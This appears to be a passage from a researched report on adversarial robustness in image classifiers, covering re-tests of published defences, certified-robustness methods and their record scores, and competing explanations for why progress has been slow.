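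The corrected re-test still found that the defence's robustness had been greatly overestimated. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first checked the original test. They modified the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack had left 61.8% accuracy, and a long run of ordinary PGD lowered this to 54.0%. Replacing the voting rule with a simple average while searching for adversarial examples, then trying the resulting pictures on the real defence, lowered it to 32.6%. Averaging over the random noise and making several smaller improvements lowered it to 11.3%, and combining this attack with a second one gave 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9%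 to 13.6%.

The evaluation used only 100 test images per dataset, so the 10.9% could be off by about six points either way. That error is far too small to explain the gap between this result and the original claim. The evaluation covered the version without adversarial training because the stronger models were not public.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a larger model under a correctly limited attack, well below the 48% he first announced and the leaderboard's 42.66%. He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two altered pictures with a short list of possible answers, and most people agreed with the network that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If a change alters what people see, the original label may no longer be right. But two pictures are too few to establish how often this happens,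 and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their alterations resembled the new class.

### How much is an announcement worth?

The 2018 and 2020 re-tests covered 22 defences, and the claims of two (9%) held up. Both used adversarial training, and their claimed accuracy was moderate. The other 20 failed, but that doesn't prove the next one will. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record of 20, which gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of holding up, or about 4.5%.

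Suppose a new paper announces a defence that differs from standard adversarial training and claims 93% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the claim is true, the problem is solved on that benchmark. Before the paper appeared, a forecaster thought there was a 1% chance that anyone had a solution. There is a 4.5% chance that the claim is right, and if it is wrong, the forecaster's estimate returns to 1%. The new probability that someone has a solution is 0.045 + 0.955 × 0.01, or about 5.5%.

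An independent re-test should change the forecaster's estimate much more than the announcement does. If 10 of 220 announced defences work as claimed, and experts can defeat nine in ten of the other 210, they defeat 189 and leave 21 that don't work. A defence that survives then has a 10 in 31 chance of working, about 32%. The nine in ten is a guess, since nobody knows how many surviving defences a better attack would defeat.

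The 4.5% may be too low because critics choose which defences to test. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) says it targeted AI-Guardian because a top security conference had accepted the defence and because it was "obviously insecure". Suppose critics test the 20 weakest of 100 defences and defeat them all, while half of the other 80 work. The survival rate among tested defences would be zero, but the true rate would be 40%.

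Nobody has tested most published defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. The researchers used an automatic filter to find 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, though some are surely about something else. They narrowed the list to 211 clearly different defences with public code, and could get the code of only 46 papers to run.

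The re-tests of 2018 and 2020 are less affected by this bias than a list of famous failures would be. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had selected, whatever the result. But they chose only one defence per idea, so they could include few of the many variants of adversarial training, some of which would probably have survived. The 2018 re-test is the least biased, because it covered every defence paper of the relevant kind at one conference. Two of the nine defences (22%) survived, though with so few papers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

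A forecaster can therefore reasonably give a striking new claim about a 5% to 20% chance of being true before anyone independent has tested it. At 20%, the announcement raises the forecaster's estimate from 1% to about 21%. The wait for a re-test is often short. The first re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere" came three months after the paper, and Fort found the bug in it within another month.

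## How far have provable guarantees come?

If the proof is correct, no later attack within the threat model can lower a certified score, so the network doesn't need re-testing against new attacks. So far, this guarantee has come with lower accuracy. At ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best provable networks provably classify about 40% of test images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network gets 73.71% right under attack. Provable guarantees have progressed much further for smaller perturbations.

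Proving robustness exactly is NP-complete for ordinary networks, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore use faster methods that may fail to certify a safe picture but should never certify an unsafe one.

### Pushing an interval through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it. It then works out the range of every number inside the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer.

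Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, 5 and 3, and the attacker may change each by 1.

1. The inputs lie in the ranges 4 to 6 and 2 to 4.
2. The first layer computes their sum, which lies between 6 and 10, and their difference, which lies between 0 and 4.
3. The last layer takes the sum, subtracts the difference, and subtracts 3 more. The result is the lead of "cat" over "dog".
4. The lowest lead is therefore 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, and the highest is 10 − 0 − 3 = 7.

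Since −1 is below zero, IBP can't certify the picture, even though "cat" always wins. The sum minus the difference is twice the second input, so the true lead lies between 1 and 5. IBP got −1 by combining a sum of 6, which requires the first input to be 4, with a difference of 4, which requires it to be 6. It tracks only the range of each number, not which inputs produced it, and in a deep network the extra width this adds to the ranges builds up from layer to layer.

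Researchers reduce the excess by training networks on the bounds. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, point out that IBP gives a loss at least as large as the true worst case, whereas adversarial training can underestimate it. A network trained to lower the IBP loss learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, but it usually makes more mistakes on clean pictures.

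In 2018 Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained networks on bounds that follow the possible outputs more closely than the boxes used in interval bound propagation (IBP). But Melis and colleagues report that training on tighter bounds has consistently worked worse than IBP. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly during training, which makes it harder to minimise.

Newer methods mix the two kinds of training. SABR (2023) pushes a small box around an adversarial example through the network instead of the full range, and MTL-IBP (2024) uses a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. Training with either loss doesn't produce a proof, so a separate program called a verifier has to check the finished network. It splits each difficult picture into sub-cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms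 in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

### Taking a vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a practical certificate in 2019, needs no knowledge of the network's interior. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. This answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the picture by less than

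$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$R$ is the certified radius, measured in ℓ2 distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ is the share that get the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share lies. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.84 because 80% of the curve lies below 0.84 standard deviations above the mean.

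Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 80% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat" and 15% as "dog". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)$ is 0.84, $\Phi^{-1}(0.15)$ is −1.04, and $R$ is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47. The guarantee holds because, if an attacker moves the picture a little, the new cloud of noisy copies still largely overlaps the old one, which limits how much the vote shares can change. In the worst case, each move of length $\sigma$ lowers the $\Phi^{-1}$ value for "cat" by 1 and raises the value for "dog" by 1. The two values meet after 0.94 such moves, a distance of 0.47, where each label would have 46% of the votes. If the vote had been 99% to 1%, the radius would have been 1.16.

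Nobody can count all possible noisy copies, so the program estimates the shares from a sample, with a small risk of error. The sample size also limits the radius. If 100,000 copies all get the same label and the accepted risk is 0.1%, the program can establish only that $p_A$ is at least 99.993%, so with $\sigma$ at 0.25, the radius can't exceed about 0.95. For example, in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), plain smoothing with that much noise certified 69.0% of handwritten digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify.

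### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A Lipschitz-bounded network is built so that moving the picture by some distance moves its list of class scores by at most $L$ times that distance, where $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. The certified radius under ℓ2 is the highest score's lead over the second highest, divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. With $L$ at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.21. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that computing this radius takes only one run of the network, whereas smoothing takes thousands.

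Ordinary networks also have such a constant, but the easy way to bound it is to multiply the layers' constants together. If each of ten layers can double a change, the bound is 1,024, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it, so the product stays at 1. They also train the network to produce large leads, because tiny leads give tiny certified radii even when the constant is small. The limit on stretching restricts what the network can learn.

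### Proofs under the standard threat model

Melis and colleagues compiled the following certified scores for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, in percent. SortNet is a Lipschitz-bounded network designed for ℓ∞, and the other methods use intervals. The years show when each method appeared, but the scores for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, who retuned the older methods and usually improved their results.

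| Year | Method | Clean | Certified at ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 54.84 | 40.39 |
| 2023 | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69 | 35.84 |

Eight years of work on interval methods has produced a gain of about half a point over a well-tuned version of the original. Kaulen and colleagues also conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. The one clear gain came from SortNet, a network designed for this problem. Its 40.39% may not be the current limit, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) mentions that Lipschitz-bounded networks of this type also improve with generated training images.

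Interval methods have done better at ℓ∞ 2/255, where each pixel value may move by only 2 steps:

| Year | Method | Clean | Certified at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| 2022 | SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 |
| 2023 | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 |
| 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 |

Both 2026 methods first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" to imitate it while keeping the student's intervals narrow. Over six runs at 2/255, De Palma's method, CC-Dist, raised average certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43% and clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255 it improved clean accuracy by about a point but made no clear difference to certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues achieved similar gains at 2/255 without a new method. They searched more thoroughly for good training settings,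 which improved SABR by more than a point on both measures.

### Why certified scores are so much lower

SortNet's 40.39% is 33 points below the best measured robustness at 8/255. Results for the AD-CERT network of Melis and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the networks themselves rather than from weak proofs. AutoAttack leaves that network with 36.69% accuracy, and the verifier certifies 35.84%. These figures are less than one point apart, so the verifier has found nearly all the robustness the network has. The network isn't very good, and it misclassifies almost half of even clean images.

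Its teacher has the same design and scores 73.55% on clean pictures and 41.99% under AutoAttack. But the verifier couldn't certify the teacher on any of the first ten pictures it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma tested 500 pictures on his own teacher, which scored 41.62% under AutoAttack, and certified none. At a perturbation size of 2/255, he certified 1.2% of pictures for a teacher that scored 73.26% under attack.

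Making this small network provably robust lowered its clean accuracy by about 20 points and its measured robustness by 5 points. Much of the remaining gap to 73.71% probably comes from the far larger network and the 300 million synthetic images that Bartoldson and colleagues used. It isn't clear that interval methods could benefit as much from them at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ordinary networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, have basic limitations at that perturbation size.

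A forecast of when provable guarantees will solve the problem therefore starts from a much lower record, which has hardly improved under this threat model since 2022.

### Faster progress under ℓ2

Researchers usually test Lipschitz-bounded networks on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 36/255. This limit lets an attacker change one of an image's 3,072 color values by 36 steps on the 0–255 scale, or all of them by about 0.65 of a step each. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the attacker can change every value by 8 steps, about 12 times as far, so scores under the two threat models are not comparable.

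The figures below come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BRONet, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All the networks are Lipschitz-bounded. A dash means neither paper gives a score for that network with generated images.

| Year | Network | Certified at ℓ2 36/255 | With generated images |
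|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 61.4 | – |
| 2022 | SOC with CRC | 66.5 | – |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 70.6 | 78.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 73.2 | 81.7 |

Without generated images, the record rose by almost 12 points in five years. Most of that gain came from work on the problem itself. Earlier designs, for example, needed a lot of computation at every training step to convert their matrices into orthogonal ones. Hu and colleagues updated the matrices in a way that kept them orthogonal, apart from small errors that they corrected once per pass through the data. They also replaced the usual image filters with a simple operation that shifts some of the numbers one position sideways, which can't enlarge the difference between two inputs.

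Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by about eight points, ten times the gain its new design had made over LiResNet. The images came from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures, and its developers had not built it for certified robustness. The images also made larger networks useful. Hu and colleagues found that LipNeXt's certified accuracy fell beyond a certain network size without the generated images, but with them it rose from 79.2% at 256 million weights to 81.7% at 512 million, with a clean accuracy of 92.7%.

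General progress doesn't always transfer so easily to provable guarantees. Attention, the central operation in today's language models and many image models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network certified at radii comparable to those of older convolutional designs.

### ImageNet and the borrowed denoiser

Randomized smoothing has no such restriction, since it can use any classifier that copes with noise. In 2022 a team led by Carlini took advantage of this by putting a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier to remove the noise from each copy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) follows the same approach on ImageNet, using two models that were not trained to resist attacks: a diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021, and BEiT, a general-purpose classifier with 88.6% clean accuracy.

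Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, list these certified scores for smoothing on ImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Year | ℓ2 radius 1 | ℓ2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with adversarial training | before 2022 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Group of classifiers voting together | 2022 | 44.4 | 30.4 |
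| Ready-made diffusion denoiser | 2022 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| DensePure | 2022 | 67.0 | 42.2 |

DensePure also uses a diffusion model, but denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote. At radius 1, the best score rose by 22 points within a year, a larger gain in certified accuracy than any of the CIFAR-10 tables shows over several years. A forecaster relying only on earlier smoothing papers would have had little reason to expect this. But the first denoiser brought no improvement at radius 2, so the size of the jump depends on the radius. DensePure still has the highest scores in the 2026 comparison.

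Smoothing takes a lot of computation. Emmanouilidis and colleagues found that certifying one photograph took about 3 minutes with plain smoothing, 26 with Carlini's method and 36 with DensePure. Lipschitz-bounded networks certify a photograph in a single run, but are far less accurate on ImageNet. LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reaches 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, up from 14.2% for LiResNet. At the much smaller radius of 36/255, LipNeXt reaches 41.2%.

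### How a certificate can still fail

Better attacks can't lower a certified score if the proof behind it is valid, but a bug in the program that issues the certificates can make the score wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. They took an ordinary digit classifier, with no special robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the certifier calculate a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier reported 98.42% certified accuracy on the 10,000 test digits at ℓ2 radius 1.58. The researchers then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.

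They found two more faults in the same program, one of them caused by rounding, and wrote a replacement whose code a proof checker verified. Some older entries in the ℓ2 record may also be slightly too high. Lai and colleagues warn that SOC layers, which the 2022 network in the table uses, only approximate an orthogonal matrix and may stretch their inputs a little.

Some papers also use "certified" for results that fall short of a proof. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 84.5% certified accuracy for their CIFAR-10 classifier at ℓ2 radius 0.25, but they estimate its Lipschitz constant with a method that can underestimate it. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the certified radius is too large. Their score therefore doesn't belong in the same series as LipNeXt's.

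Even correct certificates can overstate how well a method will do on new images. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When the team used separate images to choose the settings, every method they tried on CIFAR-10 did worse. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but tuning on those images inflates the average result.

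## Why has progress been so slow?

Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations for the slow progress on robustness, and several could be true at once. A forecaster needs to know which ones are correct. If progress has been slow because CIFAR-10 has too few photographs, it is a poor guide to how long problems with plenty of data will take. But if the cause is that networks rely on patterns people can't see, the same difficulty may appear wherever a network has to withstand an attacker.

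### Too little data

An adversarially trained network can learn to resist attacks on its training images but remain vulnerable to attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images.

They then used a simple mathematical model to show that this can happen with any learning method. Each example in the model is a list of $d$ numbers. One class follows a hidden pattern of positive and negative values, each about 1 in size, and the other class follows the reverse pattern. Random noise hides the pattern in any single number but mostly cancels out over thousands of them. A learner that has seen just one labelled example can therefore classify new ones with at most 1% error.

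That learner has also memorised the noise in the one example. This does little harm on clean inputs, because the noise in a new example is unrelated to it. But an attacker can push every number slightly in the direction that the memorised noise favours, and thousands of small pushes add up. The learner can shrink the memorised noise by averaging over more examples. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the number of examples required is

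$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the most that the attacker may change each number. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, robustness takes about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary accuracy. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 numbers per picture, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

How many extra training examples robustness requires depends on the data. If every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can undo small changes by rounding, and robustness takes hardly any more examples than accuracy does. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black or white, which may be why researchers reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST so early.

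Later results fit this explanation, since most of the gains on CIFAR-10 came from adding photographs and generated images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes, from experiments with provably robust classifiers, that the amount of training data is important. But data can't be the whole explanation, because the record-holding network trained on 300 million generated images and still fails on a quarter of attacked pictures.

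### A conflict with accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no training method can avoid this. A classifier has to guess whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue and many weak ones, say 10,000. The strong clue is itself +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 if the label is +1, or −0.03 if the label is −1, so it has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time.

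The average of all the weak clues is far more reliable. If the label is +1, this average is 0.03, give or take 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak clues. But an attacker who may change each number by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and its sign is then almost always wrong. The attack can't flip the sign of the strong clue, because a change of 0.06 is too small to turn +1 into −1, but a classifier that uses only the strong clue is right just 95% of the time.

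No classifier can be both very accurate and robust here. After the attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong clue of +1 and weak clues that point to −1. A clean input labelled −1 looks the same if its strong clue happens to be wrong, so the classifier has to give both inputs the same answer. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of clean cases and right in the other 95%, so each point of clean accuracy that the classifier gives up can buy at most 19 points of robust accuracy. If the clean error is $\delta$ and the strong clue is right with probability $p$, then

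$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More data doesn't raise these limits, because they come from the clues themselves.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real pictures are not like this. They compared CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, and even the closest pair differed by 54 steps in at least one pixel value. An attacker who can change each value by 8 steps can't get even halfway from one to the other. They proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if it compares a picture with every possible member of each class and chooses the class of the nearest one.

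Nobody has a list of every possible picture of a cat, so the proof shows that such a classifier exists without showing how to learn it. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even when a straight line can separate two classes with a gap between them, the number of examples needed to learn a robust line can grow with the dimension of the data, while the number needed to learn an accurate one doesn't. An accurate line can pass anywhere through the gap, but a robust line may have to run exactly down the middle, which the learner can find only from examples near the gap's edges.

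Yang and colleagues blame existing training methods for the lost accuracy. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it depends less on any one of them. On CIFAR-10, this raised one TRADES network's accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and slightly improved its clean accuracy. But adding dropout to plain adversarial training slightly reduced robustness.

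Tsipras and colleagues' example also depends on classes that overlap, and *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs in it are not proper adversarial examples. On real pictures, the best networks have gained both clean and robust accuracy since 2017, so the conflict between the two is not fixed. It hasn't disappeared, though, since only two of the 184 robust models that *VanillaBench* compared with a matching ordinary network had higher clean accuracy than that network, each by about 0.4 points.

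### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for something like those weak clues in real photographs. They built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a picture of a dog and pick a class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
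3. Give the altered picture the label "cat".
4. Do the same for every training picture, train a new network on the results, and test it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original pictures. A person would see no useful link between pictures and labels in the new training set, so the network must have learned from the alterations. Those alterations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

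In a harder version, each class was always given the same wrong label, so every dog became a "cat", for example. Anything a person could see in the pictures now pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and the network still scored 43.7%.

They also generated pictures that kept only the features a robust network used, then trained a new network on them without adversarial training. The new network was accurate and fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to generate the pictures instead, the new network had almost no robustness.

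On this account, adversarial examples follow from training for accuracy. A network uses any pattern that predicts the label, whether it is a visible feature such as a tail or a pattern too faint for people to see. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to find similar patterns, which would explain why a picture that fools one often fools another.

The experiments show that such patterns exist, but not that they explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built adversarial examples that don't use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests the patterns under several kinds of training and disputes that they should count as features.

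Another possible source of errors is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has numbers to store them in, so the features overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains that the overlap does little harm on natural inputs, because only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that natural data never produces. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, for example, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 word pieces using 4,096 numbers, so it has the same weakness in principle.

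Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how wide a range of images a network classifies as a cat. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible images, and any picture of a dog is close to some of them.

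If this is why adversarial examples exist, more robust networks should accept a narrower range of images. That was true across 18 networks, though even the most robust one accepted a vastly wider range than people would. This correlation doesn't prove that narrowing the range would make a network robust, but Salvatore and colleagues suspect that a network can't be robust without it. They present the problem as a warning for alignment, where a system has to behave well over an even larger space of inputs.

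### Networks that are too small

A robust network's output should change little when its input changes little, which means that its Lipschitz constant has to be small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on this constant for a network that fits its training data very closely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

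$n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ is the number of values in each, and $p$ is the number of weights. A network needs roughly $n$ weights just to fit the data. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 weights, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Lowering the limit to 1 would take $nd$ weights, about 154 million.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments on MNIST by Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and kept rising until about 3 million. The law gives 1 to 10 million weights if handwritten digits really vary in only 15 to 150 directions. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, while networks trained to be robust on ImageNet had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", but it raises the possibility that nobody had built a robust ImageNet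 classifier because every network was too small.

The proof assumes a condition called isoperimetry, under which any function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without this condition, a number of weights proportional to $n$ may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that others have extended the law to the losses that classifiers commonly use. Every version of the law gives a minimum size, and a network that meets the minimum can still fail. The law also concerns how well a network fits its training data, while the trouble on CIFAR-10 is mostly with new pictures.

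Larger networks have usually been more robust, but size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle on CIFAR-10, where a smaller network trained on more data has beaten a larger one with the same training compute. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that each tenfold increase in network size lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13 points. That average covers random changes, geometric masks and damaged pictures, so it is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches for the worst case.

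### A ceiling below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked directly why CIFAR-10 robustness was still unsolved. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained more than 200 networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted formulas to the results. Their main formula predicts the loss under attack:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

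$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. $E'$ is the loss that remains however large both become. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the training runs. $B'$ and $E'$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so better image generators lower the predicted loss.

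The formula accurately predicted results for two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also implies that network size and data should grow at about the same rate, as others had found for language models.

The formula predicts that at much larger scales, robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took a little over 10<sup>21</sup> operations, about a billion times fewer, which is a gap of 30 doublings. The estimate extrapolates a fitted curve across that gap, so the exact figure is unreliable. It also assumes the training methods of 2024. Better algorithms or network designs could lower it, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend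 working on both.

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, they showed three members of their own team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their record network got wrong. The three people scored about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the clean originals. If the people and GPT-4 got all the other 7,371 images right, the people would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set and GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

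The attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the picture now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the record network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

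Three people from one laboratory are too few to establish the size of this effect. The 25-point drop implies that they got roughly a tenth of these pictures wrong before any attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The attack was also aimed at the network, and someone who could search for pictures that fool a particular person might lower human accuracy below 90%.

Even so, the study weakens Yang and colleagues' argument about the distance between classes. They measured the distances between photographs in CIFAR-10, but an altered picture of a horse can look like a deer without being close to any deer photograph in the dataset. The true boundary between the classes may therefore be nearer than the dataset suggests.

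### A game without a real attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the field chose the wrong problem. They found more than fifty papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes unnoticeable, and found no convincing case.

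Real attackers usually have easier options than crafting adversarial examples. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, since their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch. An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. This works better against many defended networks than against undefended ones, because the defended networks make more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

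The defences also gave little protection against changes they hadn't been trained on. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They could also fool it by drawing a line across the digit at random, typically within six attempts.

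The criticism by Gilmer and colleagues also bears on the speed of progress. Spam filter designers can see which tricks spammers use and respond to those. Under the standard rules, however, every possible alteration counts, and computing the exact score is intractable. Gilmer and colleagues connect this with the long run of defences that later failed.

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagrees with parts of it, and still defends the game as basic research. In a 2018 lecture, he called it the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. He and his co-authors had hoped that a solution to this toy problem would extend to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions relied on training with the same rules used in the test, and they seemed not to extend.

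### Little commercial demand

If the standard game doesn't match any real attack, companies have little reason to pay for a solution. A robust classifier also makes more mistakes on clean pictures, which are nearly all of a product's inputs. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which will mostly encounter normal street signs, so its designer may prefer an ordinary, more accurate classifier. *VanillaBench* makes a similar point about businesses, which might accept losing two points of accuracy in exchange for protection, but could find the model unusable if it lost ten.

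The amount of computation used also suggests limited investment. By Bartoldson and colleagues' method, training the small language model Llama 7B took about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, up to 40 times as many as training the record CIFAR-10 network. Researchers have since shifted their attention to language models. The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, while papers on attacking chatbots keep appearing.

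More money might have raised the record for robustness, but spam filtering shows the limits of what money can do. Spammers have attacked filters for decades, and companies have had strong reasons to stop them. That commercial demand produced filters that people use, but not a worst-case guarantee, and Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no perfect spam classifier existed.

### Which causes would carry over?

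| Explanation | Would it affect other worst-case guarantees? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling below 100% | Mostly not | It comes from a limit that lets some pictures change their meaning |
| No real attacker | Mostly not | It concerns the choice of this game |
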